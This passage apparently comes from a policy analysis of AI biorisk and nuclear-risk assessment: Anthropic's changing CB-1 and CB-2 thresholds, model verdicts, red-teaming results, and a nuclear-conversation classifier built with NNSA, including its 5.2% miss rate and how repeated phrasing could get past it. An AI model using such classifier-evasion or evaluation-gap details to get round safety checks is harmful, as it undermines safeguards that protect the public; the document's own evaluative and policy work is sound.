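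Zhang and colleagues had the same problem. Claude Opus 4 was released halfway through their study, only 11% of participants used it, and the results came out nine months after its release.

Some of the delay is hard to avoid. Participants in the laboratory trial spent roughly 23,000 hours on it, and a version large enough to detect a doubling would need more than 70,000. Researchers then have to analyse the results and check that publishing them is safe. Ho and Berg suggest running laboratory trials at regular intervals, perhaps every six months, instead of for every model. That would be a clear improvement, but the results would still usually be about the previous generation of models. Reflection has begun its own laboratory trials for more capable models.

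The people using AI change as well as the models. Novices in 2026 have had another year of practice with AI and can hand work to agents that did not exist in the same form in 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

If a trial finds large uplift, the finding will probably hold for later models, which are rarely less capable. A finding of no uplift applies only to the models in the trial and weaker ones, so a developer cannot use it to show that a new model is safe. Developers therefore have to make each release decision without the best evidence against uplift.

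## How a capability threshold is judged

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model has reached a threshold. Its evidence is scores from tests that are mostly too easy for current models, the opinions of a few experts, and trials of older models. The decision depends heavily on how the developer has worded the threshold and on what its rules require when the evidence is inconclusive.

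### The wording of the thresholds

Anthropic's revisions to its thresholds show how much the wording matters. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower threshold, CBRN-3, if it could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it. Its successor, CB-1, keeps most of that wording, but in the current version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it no longer covers nuclear and radiological weapons, and the chemical or biological weapon must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". A model that could only help someone make a crude chemical weapon might have met CBRN-3 as written but would not meet CB-1.

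Neither version defines "significantly", and sensible people could disagree about whether, say, doubling a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10% is enough.

The higher threshold has changed much more. Anthropic added CBRN-4 in March 2025, for models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. That uplift could include designing a novel weapon or greatly speeding up an existing process. CB-2, which replaced CBRN-4, covers only novel weapons. Since Anthropic reworded it in May 2026, a model reaches CB-2 if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to developing such weapons.

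Anthropic explains the new wording in footnotes. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse. The attackers are a team with, for example, millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. The scarce experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. Anthropic compares what the team could do with the model to what it could do with the best AI of 2023. Fixing the baseline in 2023 is a good idea because a developer then cannot excuse each new model by saying that the previous one already helped almost as much.

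| Threshold | In force | Who gets the help | What the model can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Until February 2026 | People with basic technical training | Significantly help them make and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| CB-1 | Since February 2026 | People with basic technical training | Significantly help them make and deploy a potentially catastrophic chemical or biological weapon |
| CBRN-4 | March 2025 to February 2026 | Moderately resourced state programmes | Substantially uplift their CBRN weapons development |
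| CB-2, first wording | February to May 2026 | Moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Significantly help them develop novel weapons |
| CB-2, current wording | Since May 2026 | Well-resourced teams | Replace a world-leading specialist in developing a novel weapon |

OpenAI also has two levels for biology, High and Critical. The Critical level includes fully automated production, which has no equivalent in Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 levels because both depend on how much help a person or team receives. Google DeepMind has "critical" and "tracked" levels.

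### What a developer must do when a model crosses

The 2025 policy linked each threshold to an AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of protections. CBRN-3 required ASL-3, which meant protecting the model against misuse and its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft by attackers other than states. For CBRN-4, Anthropic expected to require ASL-4. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to define it before training or deploying any model that reached the threshold.

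The 2025 policy also had a rule for doubtful cases. Anthropic first checked whether a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully tested. If so, Anthropic had to show through comprehensive testing that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. If the company could not show this, it would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and then check that the model did not need ASL-4 as well.

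Version 3, from February 2026, sets out a company plan and an industry recommendation for each threshold. For CB-1, Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its models, whether used or stolen, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it.

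The gap between Anthropic's own plan and its recommendation for the industry is much wider for CB-2. Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon, and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early. It recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to get round the safeguards reliably or cause a catastrophe with stolen weights. This would probably require security at roughly SL4, a demanding level on RAND's scale for protecting model weights. Anthropic does not promise to reach SL4 if its competitors don't.

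A CB-2 verdict would therefore burden Anthropic much less than a CBRN-4 verdict would have under the old policy. One advantage is that the company has less reason to avoid the verdict, but the verdict would also lead to less protection than the original policy seemed to promise.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic blames a combination of unclear evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements at the higher safety levels that one company could hardly meet alone. It describes the evidence as being in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but these tests are too weak to show that the risk is high.

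This uncertainty also affected Anthropic's plan to persuade others to act. The company had hoped that when a model reached a threshold, it could show the evidence to governments and other developers. It found that being careful because it was unsure was a weak argument for asking them to spend money. Governments had also moved slowly, and US policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.

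On the higher safety levels, Anthropic cited RAND's judgment that SL5, the standard for stopping the most capable states, is "currently not possible". It could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy. Instead it replaced some of its commitments with nonbinding public goals that it grades itself on, and with Risk Reports every three to six months. *Section 2*, a summary of the Mythos Preview system card, describes the result as less emphasis on binary thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk.

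Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that it might not be able to keep its old commitments, instead of quietly redefining them. But the original policy was meant to bind the company when those commitments became hard to keep, and Anthropic rewrote it as its models were getting closer to that point.

The new policy also gives outsiders less to check. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good risk assessment. It suggests that third parties should eventually decide whose arguments are adequate, but for now each developer judges its own arguments.

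### The verdicts from Opus 4 to Mythos 5.2

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help novices, and its rule for doubtful cases made that enough. The policy worked as intended here. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, which had to be ready before it knew whether the model was dangerous.

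The 2026 verdicts follow a consistent pattern:

| Model | Date | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Likely crossed | Not reached |
| Mythos 5 | June | Treated as reached | Not reached, but "much less clear" than before |
| Opus 5 | July | Treated as reached | Not reached |
| Mythos 5.1 | September | Treated as reached | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
| Mythos 5.2 | November | Biology safeguards kept on the public version | Not reached |

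Anthropic is inconsistent about how sure it is that a model has crossed the CB-1 threshold. It judges in the summary of the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model "has CB-1 capabilities". Later in the card, it says that it is hard to be fully confident whether a model passes the threshold, and that it has "conservatively treated" earlier models as having done so. Elsewhere it says only that Mythos 5.1's capabilities may cross the threshold.

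Anthropic says that once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, it may spend less time discussing whether a model has crossed it. That makes sense for Anthropic, which would act the same way in either case. It is less useful to a government or a competitor, because they learn only that Anthropic is treating the model as if it could help a novice make a weapon, not whether it can.

The CB-2 verdicts get more explanation. Anthropic gives four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. It had already seen two of them in Mythos 5:

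- The model rarely has original ideas. It recombines published work well, but tends to arrive at the same design however people prompt it.
- Its strategic judgment is poor. It accepts the user's framing and overlooks how errors add up over a long project.

Red-teaming of Mythos 5.1 added two more:

- The model sometimes misrepresents what earlier research concluded, although it now almost never invents a citation.
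- It is badly calibrated on technical detail, and produces plans that ignore limits on staff or laboratory space.

Better prompting and software helped somewhat, but the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained. Anthropic's own science fellows also joined the red-teaming for the first time. The model contributed a lot to their plans, but the plans were only marginally feasible, and the fellows had to rely on their own expertise to get useful answers.

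These are good reasons to doubt that the model could replace a world-leading specialist. The most convincing is its lack of original ideas, since a novel weapon requires some. The other weaknesses are less reassuring, because the team Anthropic has in mind, a group of recent PhDs, could catch some of the misread papers and unrealistic plans and supply its own strategic judgment.

The red-teaming also had a flaw that favoured a verdict of "not crossed". Most participants used a version of the model without safety training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in that version. Anthropic found similar weaknesses in the released model, so it kept the verdict but with modestly less confidence.

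Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. The system card passages he quotes give familiar reasons, including "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" and a tendency to overrate small variations on existing work. He objects to the process, in which Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then goes by what he calls "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, but he wants to know what result would have triggered the threshold, which Anthropic's published wording does not specify.

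### The narrower test for novel weapons

Anthropic changed the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026 and says it did so to "better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic calls the change a clarification, not a substantive revision.

There is a decent case for the new wording. Any good research assistant significantly helps a team of scientists, so a threshold based on significant help to experts could soon cover every frontier model, including ones that add little danger. Whether a model can replace a rare specialist is a more specific question, and Frontier Design Group tried to answer it through exercises with generalist and specialist biologists.

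But the change seems to be more than a clarification, because a model can now give significant uplift and still fall below the threshold. Mowshowitz accepts the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but objects to making it the only one. If a model lets a team's existing specialist test ten ideas in the time that one used to take, the team is much more likely to succeed, even though the model has replaced nobody.

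In June, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 did not cross the new CB-2, though it might well have crossed the old one. Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the wording of CB-2 that Anthropic had dropped a few weeks earlier, except that it does not specify novel weapons.

The timing also resembles that of an earlier change. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop. Previously it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Both changes may have been sensible, but a company that relaxes its rules just before they apply cannot expect outsiders to trust them much.

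Mowshowitz now takes these policies seriously but not literally. If a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He also expects the company to treat a plainly dangerous model as having crossed the threshold, even if it technically falls short. He thinks both Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly decided well so far. He would still like them to honour a threshold even when they think it shouldn't count, because committing in advance is meant to guard against the excuses people find when they are in a hurry to release something.

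The rewording had less effect than it might have, because Anthropic gave Mythos 5 wider biology safeguards anyway. Those safeguards are most of what its plan for CB-2 requires. The plan also requires Anthropic to identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and give policymakers recommendations about them. Anthropic may be doing this voluntarily, but its policy does not oblige it to while the verdict is that CB-2 has not been reached. If that verdict is wrong, governments have the most to lose, because they might not get the recommendations.

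### The independent review of the Mythos 5.1 verdict

The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 verdict agreed that the model probably falls short of CB-2. They had only the public evidence, so their agreement shows that the verdict is a reasonable reading of what Anthropic published, but not whether the unpublished evidence also supports it.

Besides the small number of experts, the reviewers' main worry was that relying on expert judgment will not remain workable. Specialists need time to probe a model and write down their impressions. If models improve faster and companies allow less time for testing before release, the experts' judgment may be out of date by the time they give it. A company may also use a powerful model internally before anyone has finished assessing it. Automated tests would be faster, but the reviewers knew of no new automated CB-2 test from Anthropic since 28 May. They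 thought this level of evaluation would probably be too shallow for stronger models.

The reviewers also noted that Anthropic had given METR and others a near-final version of the model to test for dangers from autonomous AI, but had disclosed no such outside assessment of chemical and biological risk. They found this very worrying and wanted independent checks for Mythos 5.1 itself, not only for later models. SecureBio had already done a similar assessment of one of Anthropic's Risk Reports, so such checks are feasible.

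Anthropic's own rules do not guarantee an external review. The policy requires one for Risk Reports in some circumstances, but Anthropic defines a "highly capable" model, the term it uses in connection with that review, by the automation of AI research, not biology. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints directors to Anthropic's board, has also been able to request a review. Mowshowitz says the Trust had not requested one for the August report and thinks it should next time.

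Outside groups tested Opus 5.5 before its release, but the biological assessment of Anthropic's strongest model most needs a second opinion, because second opinions are most useful when the first was uncertain.

### Which side has to prove its case

*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* makes a more general objection to verdicts of this kind, which is that the evidence will tend to favour "not crossed" even if everyone involved is honest. Evaluators cannot ethically test whether a model can take a team all the way to a novel weapon, so they can only test proxies, such as knowledge, planning and individual tasks. They need evidence that the model covers nearly the whole process to conclude that it has crossed CB-2, but one missing or uncertain part is enough to conclude that it has not.

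The Mythos 5.1 verdict fits this description well. Anthropic calls each of the four weaknesses disqualifying, and two of them were additions to the list for Mythos 5. If the next model has better ideas, evaluators can still cite poor judgment as a weakness, and if that improves too, they can probably find another.

This reasoning has some merit, because a single weakness can stop a project if the team cannot make up for it by other means. But Anthropic's evidence mostly shows that the model has weaknesses, and little of it shows whether a capable team could work around them.

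The tendency to judge a threshold "not crossed" also comes from the rules as much as from the evidence. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has treated models as crossing the threshold for helping novices when it was in doubt, using the same sort of proxies. Under the 2025 policy, it would also have had to treat Mythos 5 as crossing the higher threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. That would have been hard to show, because Anthropic called its own verdict "much less clear" than earlier ones. In 2025, though, treating a model as having crossed the higher threshold would have required an ASL-4 standard that did not exist. Anthropic can meet most of its current obligations for CB-2 with safeguards it already uses, so applying the old rule to CB-2 would now be practical.

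The size of the possible harm is another reason to apply it. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's August estimates for a novel weapon are a 1% to 10% chance that a given actor makes an attempt, a 1% to 10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5% to 20% chance per decade that someone then releases the weapon, deliberately or not. Multiplying the low figures gives one in 200,000 for each actor, and the high figures give one in 500. With ten such actors, the totals would be about one in 20,000 and one in 50, which match the low and high estimates he quotes.

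A model that crossed CB-2 would raise the chance of success. At the high end, if that chance went from 10% to 30%, the total probability of an event that Anthropic expects to be at least ten times as damaging as Covid-19 would rise from about 2% to 6% per decade. Mowshowitz thinks that several of the inputs are too low, and he asks how anyone can estimate the chance of success without first deciding how much AI helps. Even on Anthropic's numbers, wrongly deciding that a model has not crossed the threshold could do far more harm than wrongly deciding that it has. The latter mistake mostly means that legitimate biologists have more questions blocked.

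When Anthropic does not know whether a model has crossed the threshold, it could say so and say that it will act as though the model has, as it did with Opus 4. If companies announced on weak evidence that every model had crossed, people would stop listening.

### A spectrum and not a line

Some of the difficulty is particular to biology. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* compares biology with cyberattacks, where experts had been describing the milestones towards a dangerous model for years. A model that finds a software flaw can write and run the code to exploit it, all on a computer. Little separates the ability to do harm from the harm itself, so evaluators can test nearly the whole attack.

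Even with AI help, a person making a biological weapon still has to get materials and equipment and do the laboratory work. SecureBio therefore expects the danger to grow gradually as models provide more help, rather than appear at a single clear threshold. It warns that policymakers may be surprised both by which capabilities should count as dangerous and by when they arrive. Its Bio Capabilities Index combines several tests into one score, which has risen steadily across generations of models, but a rising score cannot show how much help from AI should prompt a government to step in.

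If danger increases gradually, it makes sense to have more than two thresholds. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers keep CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and add warning levels between them. Each level would concern one bottleneck, such as knowledge or execution, and would depend on something a developer can measure, such as how long participants in a trial take to finish a task or how much a human has to correct the model's work. The developer would announce in advance which results trigger which safeguards, and would have to justify doing nothing after a worrying result.

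Before the exercise with Mythos 5.2, for example, Anthropic could have announced that it would widen its safeguards if graders thought the plans would take more than ten working days to reproduce without the model. Mythos 5.2, at 15 days, would have triggered the wider safeguards, and Opus 5.5, at 8.4 days, would not have. The announcement would also have given Mowshowitz an answer to his question about what result counts.

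The same example shows the weakness of the idea. The number of days was only an estimate, and the graders rated the plans' feasibility low, so the warning would have been about plans that probably would not work. Developers can also set a limit too high or too low. In 2025 Anthropic set an upper limit for its planning trial that may have been impossible for any model to reach, however dangerous it was. If a limit is too low, every new model will exceed it and people will learn to ignore the warning. The proposal leaves the choice of levels, which is most of the work, to people with more expertise.

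Even so, warning levels would be an improvement. Even a badly chosen number is public, so outsiders can criticise it before the results come in, which they cannot do with a judgment that a company forms afterwards. Google DeepMind's "tracked" level is a step in this direction. For the automation of AI research, Anthropic writes that it may be sensible to add "earlier, and/or easier-to-measure, thresholds" with lighter obligations. The argument for such thresholds seems at least as strong in biology, where CB-2 is so hard to test directly.

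### Safeguards before the verdict

Developers often act before they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic did so with Opus 4, and again when it gave Mythos 5 and 5.1 wider biology safeguards than its weaker models while maintaining that neither had reached CB-2. It has kept this arrangement for the latest version. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public model with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted one for which research organisations can apply. In August, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, Axios reported.

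This practice has probably done more for safety than any of the verdicts. Nobody has to settle whether a model is just above or just below an unclear threshold, and the developer has time to find out how well the safeguards work before they are badly needed.

Its weakness is that it depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic chose to widen the safeguards on Mythos 5. No threshold required this, so the company could narrow them again if customers complained or a competitor offered fewer restrictions. A less careful company could reach the same verdict of "not crossed" from the same evidence without adding any safeguards.

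Governments can step in, but they have not yet worked out how to do it well. According to SecureBio, after Anthropic released Fable to the public, officials began to fear that people could get round its safeguards against cyberattacks, and raised their concerns through informal channels. The Commerce Department then reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it worldwide. The department has since lifted its restrictions but can reimpose them.

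That happened in a field with a comparatively clear threshold. SecureBio expects an improvised response to be more dangerous in biology, and wants independent testing and common standards in place beforehand. Even with those in place, someone would need the authority to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, and SecureBio leaves policymakers to decide who.

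## How nuclear risks are assessed

A government agency already does the most important tests of AI models for nuclear weapons risks, because it holds the classified information testers need. Physicists with security clearances could tell whether a model had worked out a government secret, but they could not explain it to the company.

US law also makes nuclear risks harder to assess. Under the Atomic Energy Act, certain information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never seen a government document. *AI “Born Secret”?*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, considers how this "born secret" doctrine might apply to AI. It suggests that the government is more likely to have grounds to act as models approach the ability of a physics undergraduate. Under this doctrine, a company that wrote a very good test of nuclear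 weapons knowledge might produce secret information in the answer key, as might a model that passed the test.

Tests can be public if they stay general enough. The planning trial by Gupta and colleagues, one of the few public measurements in the field, did this for nuclear weapons and for radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.

### What the agency tests and what the company learns

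The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) leads the testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk for the whole US government, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page. Its work with Anthropic began in April 2024. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) describes a pilot that started with Claude 3 Sonnet, moved to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and was due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

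NNSA staff test the model in a secure setting, then tell the company only what it is allowed to know. In this case they gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic needed the list because it could see what people really ask but did not know what a dangerous conversation would look like. NNSA had that knowledge and wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff use it, but it could not see what people ask because Anthropic could not hand over its users' conversations.

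The Department of Energy, whose NNSA runs the tests, is also a customer for AI. It uses AI to speed up simulations of the nuclear stockpile, and hopes that AI could drastically shorten the time needed to field a new weapon. Anthropic hopes to expand its partnership with the department, and its account of the partnership lists the nuclear project alongside the rollout of Claude at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Both sides therefore have a reason to stay on good terms. This doesn't show that the tests are lenient, and NNSA has its own strong reasons to stop nuclear secrets from leaking.

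### The nuclear classifier

In August 2025, Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with NNSA and the national laboratories. Anthropic's staff turned the list of indicators into a system that labels nuclear conversations as concerning or benign in real time. To test it without real conversations, they took example prompts from NNSA and generated hundreds more, some harmful and some harmless. NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the right labels, Anthropic refined the system, and the two repeated the cycle.

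In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, labelling 96.2% of all prompts correctly. It missed the other 5.2% of harmful prompts, which is a more dangerous mistake than flagging harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first described that 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had flagged, but later corrected this.

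The classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and these misses made up 3.8% of all prompts, so about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If there were about 315, the classifier would have missed about 12 of 230 harmful prompts and correctly passed about 85 harmless ones.

Eighty-five harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms will be rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations would make no mistakes on 85 of them more than 40% of the time. If ten out of a million conversations about nuclear topics were dangerous, that classifier would raise about 10,000 false alarms, and someone would have to find the nine or ten real cases it caught among them.

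In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about the news when events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons. Anthropic fixed these cases with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together to give the reviewer more context. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately concerning, so the test was fairly easy. Anthropic says the system performed well on real traffic but does not give rates.

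A 5.2% miss rate could be good enough against someone who needs help many times. If misses were independent, the chance of missing three harmful conversations in a row would be about one in 7,000. But they probably aren't, since someone who gets past the classifier once will probably ask the same way again. Anthropic was also running the classifier on only a percentage of its traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, so the classifier couldn't catch harmful conversations in the rest.

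Anthropic planned to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build something similar with NNSA. That would be useful because an attacker can choose the developer with the weakest monitoring.

### From weapon knowledge to guarded sites

Researchers can work around the secrecy by studying less sensitive topics. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's January 2026 findings came from workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation that covered theft and sabotage at civilian sites but not weapon design.

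Some older evidence supports this choice. The Princeton article quotes Phillips, a physics student who wanted to show that an average student could design a bomb on paper. He hoped the government would conclude that plutonium needed stronger safeguards.

The experts expected AI to make existing threats worse rather than create new ones. Nuclear sites rely on several independent layers of protection, with the strictest measures for the most dangerous material. The Frontier Model Forum points out that these measures work partly because attackers know little about how a particular site is protected. But the civilian nuclear industry publishes a lot about itself for public accountability. A model that can gather and combine these documents makes publishing them riskier than it was when people had to request them and read them one by one.

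*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Lackner and Kara, 2025) covers the same consultations from the Vienna centre's side. The experts thought AI would help attackers more with preparation than with the attack itself, because attacking the highest-risk sites would probably require getting inside. Some doubted that the newest models add much, since older software can also sift large amounts of data, but nobody measured the effect.

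An AI company would have difficulty measuring how much its model could help someone attack a nuclear site. SecureBio can write a question about virology whose answer would be useful to an attacker anywhere. In nuclear security, it is difficult to identify harmful knowledge that doesn't depend on a particular site's weaknesses, which the operator and regulator keep secret. An operator could measure the risk much more easily by asking a model what the public record reveals about its site and comparing the answer with the truth. It could then change either the record or the site's protection.

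Lackner and Kara conclude that the nuclear security community will have to do a disproportionate share of the work of reducing these risks. They want developers to stop models from reconstructing sensitive information about sites, but think no developer could foresee every route to misuse across so many different facilities. Anyone can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published.

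The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI companies, paid for the workshops, which is a reason to be a little wary of a conclusion that gives most of the work to others. However, the argument about open-weight models holds regardless of who paid for it, because a site is not safe if its safety depends on every AI company in the world having good safeguards. The Forum itself is less definite, and says it is unclear which industry is best placed to act.

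Lackner and Kara also recommend regular informal meetings between the two communities, where people can speak without attribution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) supports this idea. At a roundtable of more than 60 people in February 2026, mostly about military uses of AI, participants described a "translation problem". Policymakers don't know the models well enough to write precise rules, and developers don't know how nuclear operations work. Murphy, in *Two Black Boxes*, calls for shared literacy after visiting the Bay Area with a new training programme for mid-career professionals. These proposals are modest, but Lackner and Kara say that few people are expert in both fields, and more tests won't help much if nobody can interpret them.

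The Forum plans to develop shared threat models and tests that need no classified information. If it succeeds, companies could do more of the assessment themselves, but only for the unclassified parts of the problem.

### Threats to the people who run nuclear forces

The consultations covered civilian sites and non-state attackers. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) use "nuclear security" much more broadly in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, to include preventing nuclear war. They interviewed 32 experts for this Nuclear Threat Initiative study and explicitly set aside whether AI gives uplift to low-capability attackers.

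Many of the experts' worries were about the staff of nuclear forces. Phones, apps and commercial databases reveal a great deal about these people, and AI can help an adversary use that information to deceive or pressure many of them at once. Traditional vetting looks for staff who are already unreliable, so it offers less protection if an adversary can work out how to influence people who were reliable when hired.

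Governments often promise to keep a human in control of nuclear decisions, but Shaw and colleagues argue that this may not be enough if AI has corrupted the information leaders receive. They recommend that Congress set up a commission on innovation in nuclear security.

The study presents a range of views without a consensus and does not estimate how likely any of these dangers is. It is most useful as a reminder that NNSA's tests of Claude would miss some dangers. A model that refuses every question about weapons could still help someone write thousands of persuasive messages to the staff of a missile base.

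### A race between hiding and detecting

The interviewees also doubted that governments could remain confident of finding secret nuclear weapons programmes. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) models this concern for states. Expertise is more useful to a state than to a terrorist group because a state may be able to produce its own nuclear material.

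Each side gets a score. Technology that helps states build weapons in secret, P, starts at 20, and technology that helps others detect them, D, starts at 50. P rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, since commercial AI improves without waiting for anyone. D rises in occasional jumps, because governments have tended to improve detection after a crisis. The model turns the gap into the chance that a secret programme escapes detection:

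*chance of escape = 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(−0.4 × (P − D)))*

When the sides are level, an attempt has a 45% chance of escaping detection. This chance never exceeds 90%, because Allison and Herzog assume that monitoring always has at least a 10% chance of success. They also assume one attempt every twenty years on average, based on about ten capable states that each have a 0.5% chance of trying in any year. Multiplying the attempt rate by the chance of escape and adding up the results over ten years gives the expected number of undetected attempts.

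The analysis covers three speeds of progress in P, with starting doubling times of three years, about two years, and seven months. It also includes a case with a large early investment in detection, with three big improvements in the first six years instead of two small ones later. In another version, states try up to four times as often once hiding is clearly easier.

| Progress in hiding | Ordinary detection | Early investment | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Early investment, more attempts |
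|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.17 | About 0 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

A value of 0.17 means a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt in the decade, and 1.44 means a 76% chance. With a constant attempt rate, no value could exceed 0.45, so a value of 0.40 means that nearly every attempt that could escape detection does. Early investment does little to help in that case because, even with it, the ability to hide attempts overtakes the ability to detect them within about a year and a half.

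Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, which is wise because the results depend heavily on the assumptions. In the slowest scenario, early investment seems to remove the risk almost entirely. But under their formula, hiding overtakes detection after 10.3 years, about four months after the calculation stops, so the investment postpones the danger by about four years rather than removing it. Detection never rises above 82 in any scenario, while hiding rises toward 120, so detection cannot stay ahead in the model. The conclusion that detection alone may not be enough is therefore partly an assumption.

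The formula's estimate for today is also odd. With a gap of 30 points, it gives a secret programme about one chance in 180,000 of escaping detection, yet Allison and Herzog calibrate it to a detection rate of about 90% and say that inspectors largely missed Iraq's extensive programme before 1991. They check the number of attempts against programmes that governments discovered, which excludes any that stayed secret. They also write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but their formula gives a fall of about 6%.

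When technology for hiding nuclear programmes improves quickly, upgrading detection two years earlier reduces the risk more than making the upgrade twice as large. That is a good reason not to wait for the next crisis. It is unclear, though, whether AI makes hiding easier at anything like the speed at which models improve. Allison and Herzog discuss Montgomery's view that states may struggle to absorb new technologies into nuclear programmes. They reply that general-purpose AI spreads so widely that states will already have people who can use it. But running a secret industrial programme takes much more than having people who can use a chatbot.

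### Khlaaf's objections

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to how AI companies assess catastrophic risks in general. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) is mostly about military AI and was written a few months before Anthropic announced the nuclear classifier, but several of its arguments also apply to the partnership.

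Chauncey Starr, an engineer who pioneered the analysis of nuclear risk, thought that in a democracy technical experts should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether it is acceptable. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both jobs. Anthropic's partnership with NNSA partly addresses this objection, because a public agency does the testing rather than the company. But neither Anthropic nor NNSA has announced a limit like Starr's, and a secret judgment by officials would still leave the public out of the decision.

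Khlaaf and West also consider AI red-teaming a poor substitute for established safety engineering, in which a system has to meet a stated target in a defined setting. One of their examples is a four-level scale for safety equipment. Equipment at the lowest level fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, and equipment at the highest level fails no more than 0.01% of those times. The nuclear classifier, with a 5.2% miss rate, would belong in the lowest level.

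That comparison is a bit harsh, since the classifier is one layer among several and a missed conversation is very far from a nuclear explosion. Specifying a setting in advance is also hard when the hazard is a person who adapts. The engineers' approach would still be better in one respect, because Anthropic would have to state an acceptable miss rate beforehand.

Another objection is that planners worry about the wrong things. *Mind the Gap* (2024), an earlier paper that Khlaaf co-wrote, argues that a "fixation on hypothetical CBRN weapons" has distracted policymakers from the use of commercial models, and the personal data in them, for surveillance and military targeting. In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she says that Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm current AI could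 do. Attention is limited, but the classifier is a small project, and Anthropic left nuclear weapons out of the main analysis in its first Risk Report, so a charge that the company has a fixation on nuclear weapons in particular is hard to support.

In Khlaaf's strongest argument, she and West warn that corporate secrecy and military classification together shield AI systems from independent scrutiny. Tests of AI models for nuclear risks involve both. Anthropic can truthfully say that the details belong to the government, and NNSA that they are classified, which leaves nobody else able to check the work.

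### A partnership under political strain

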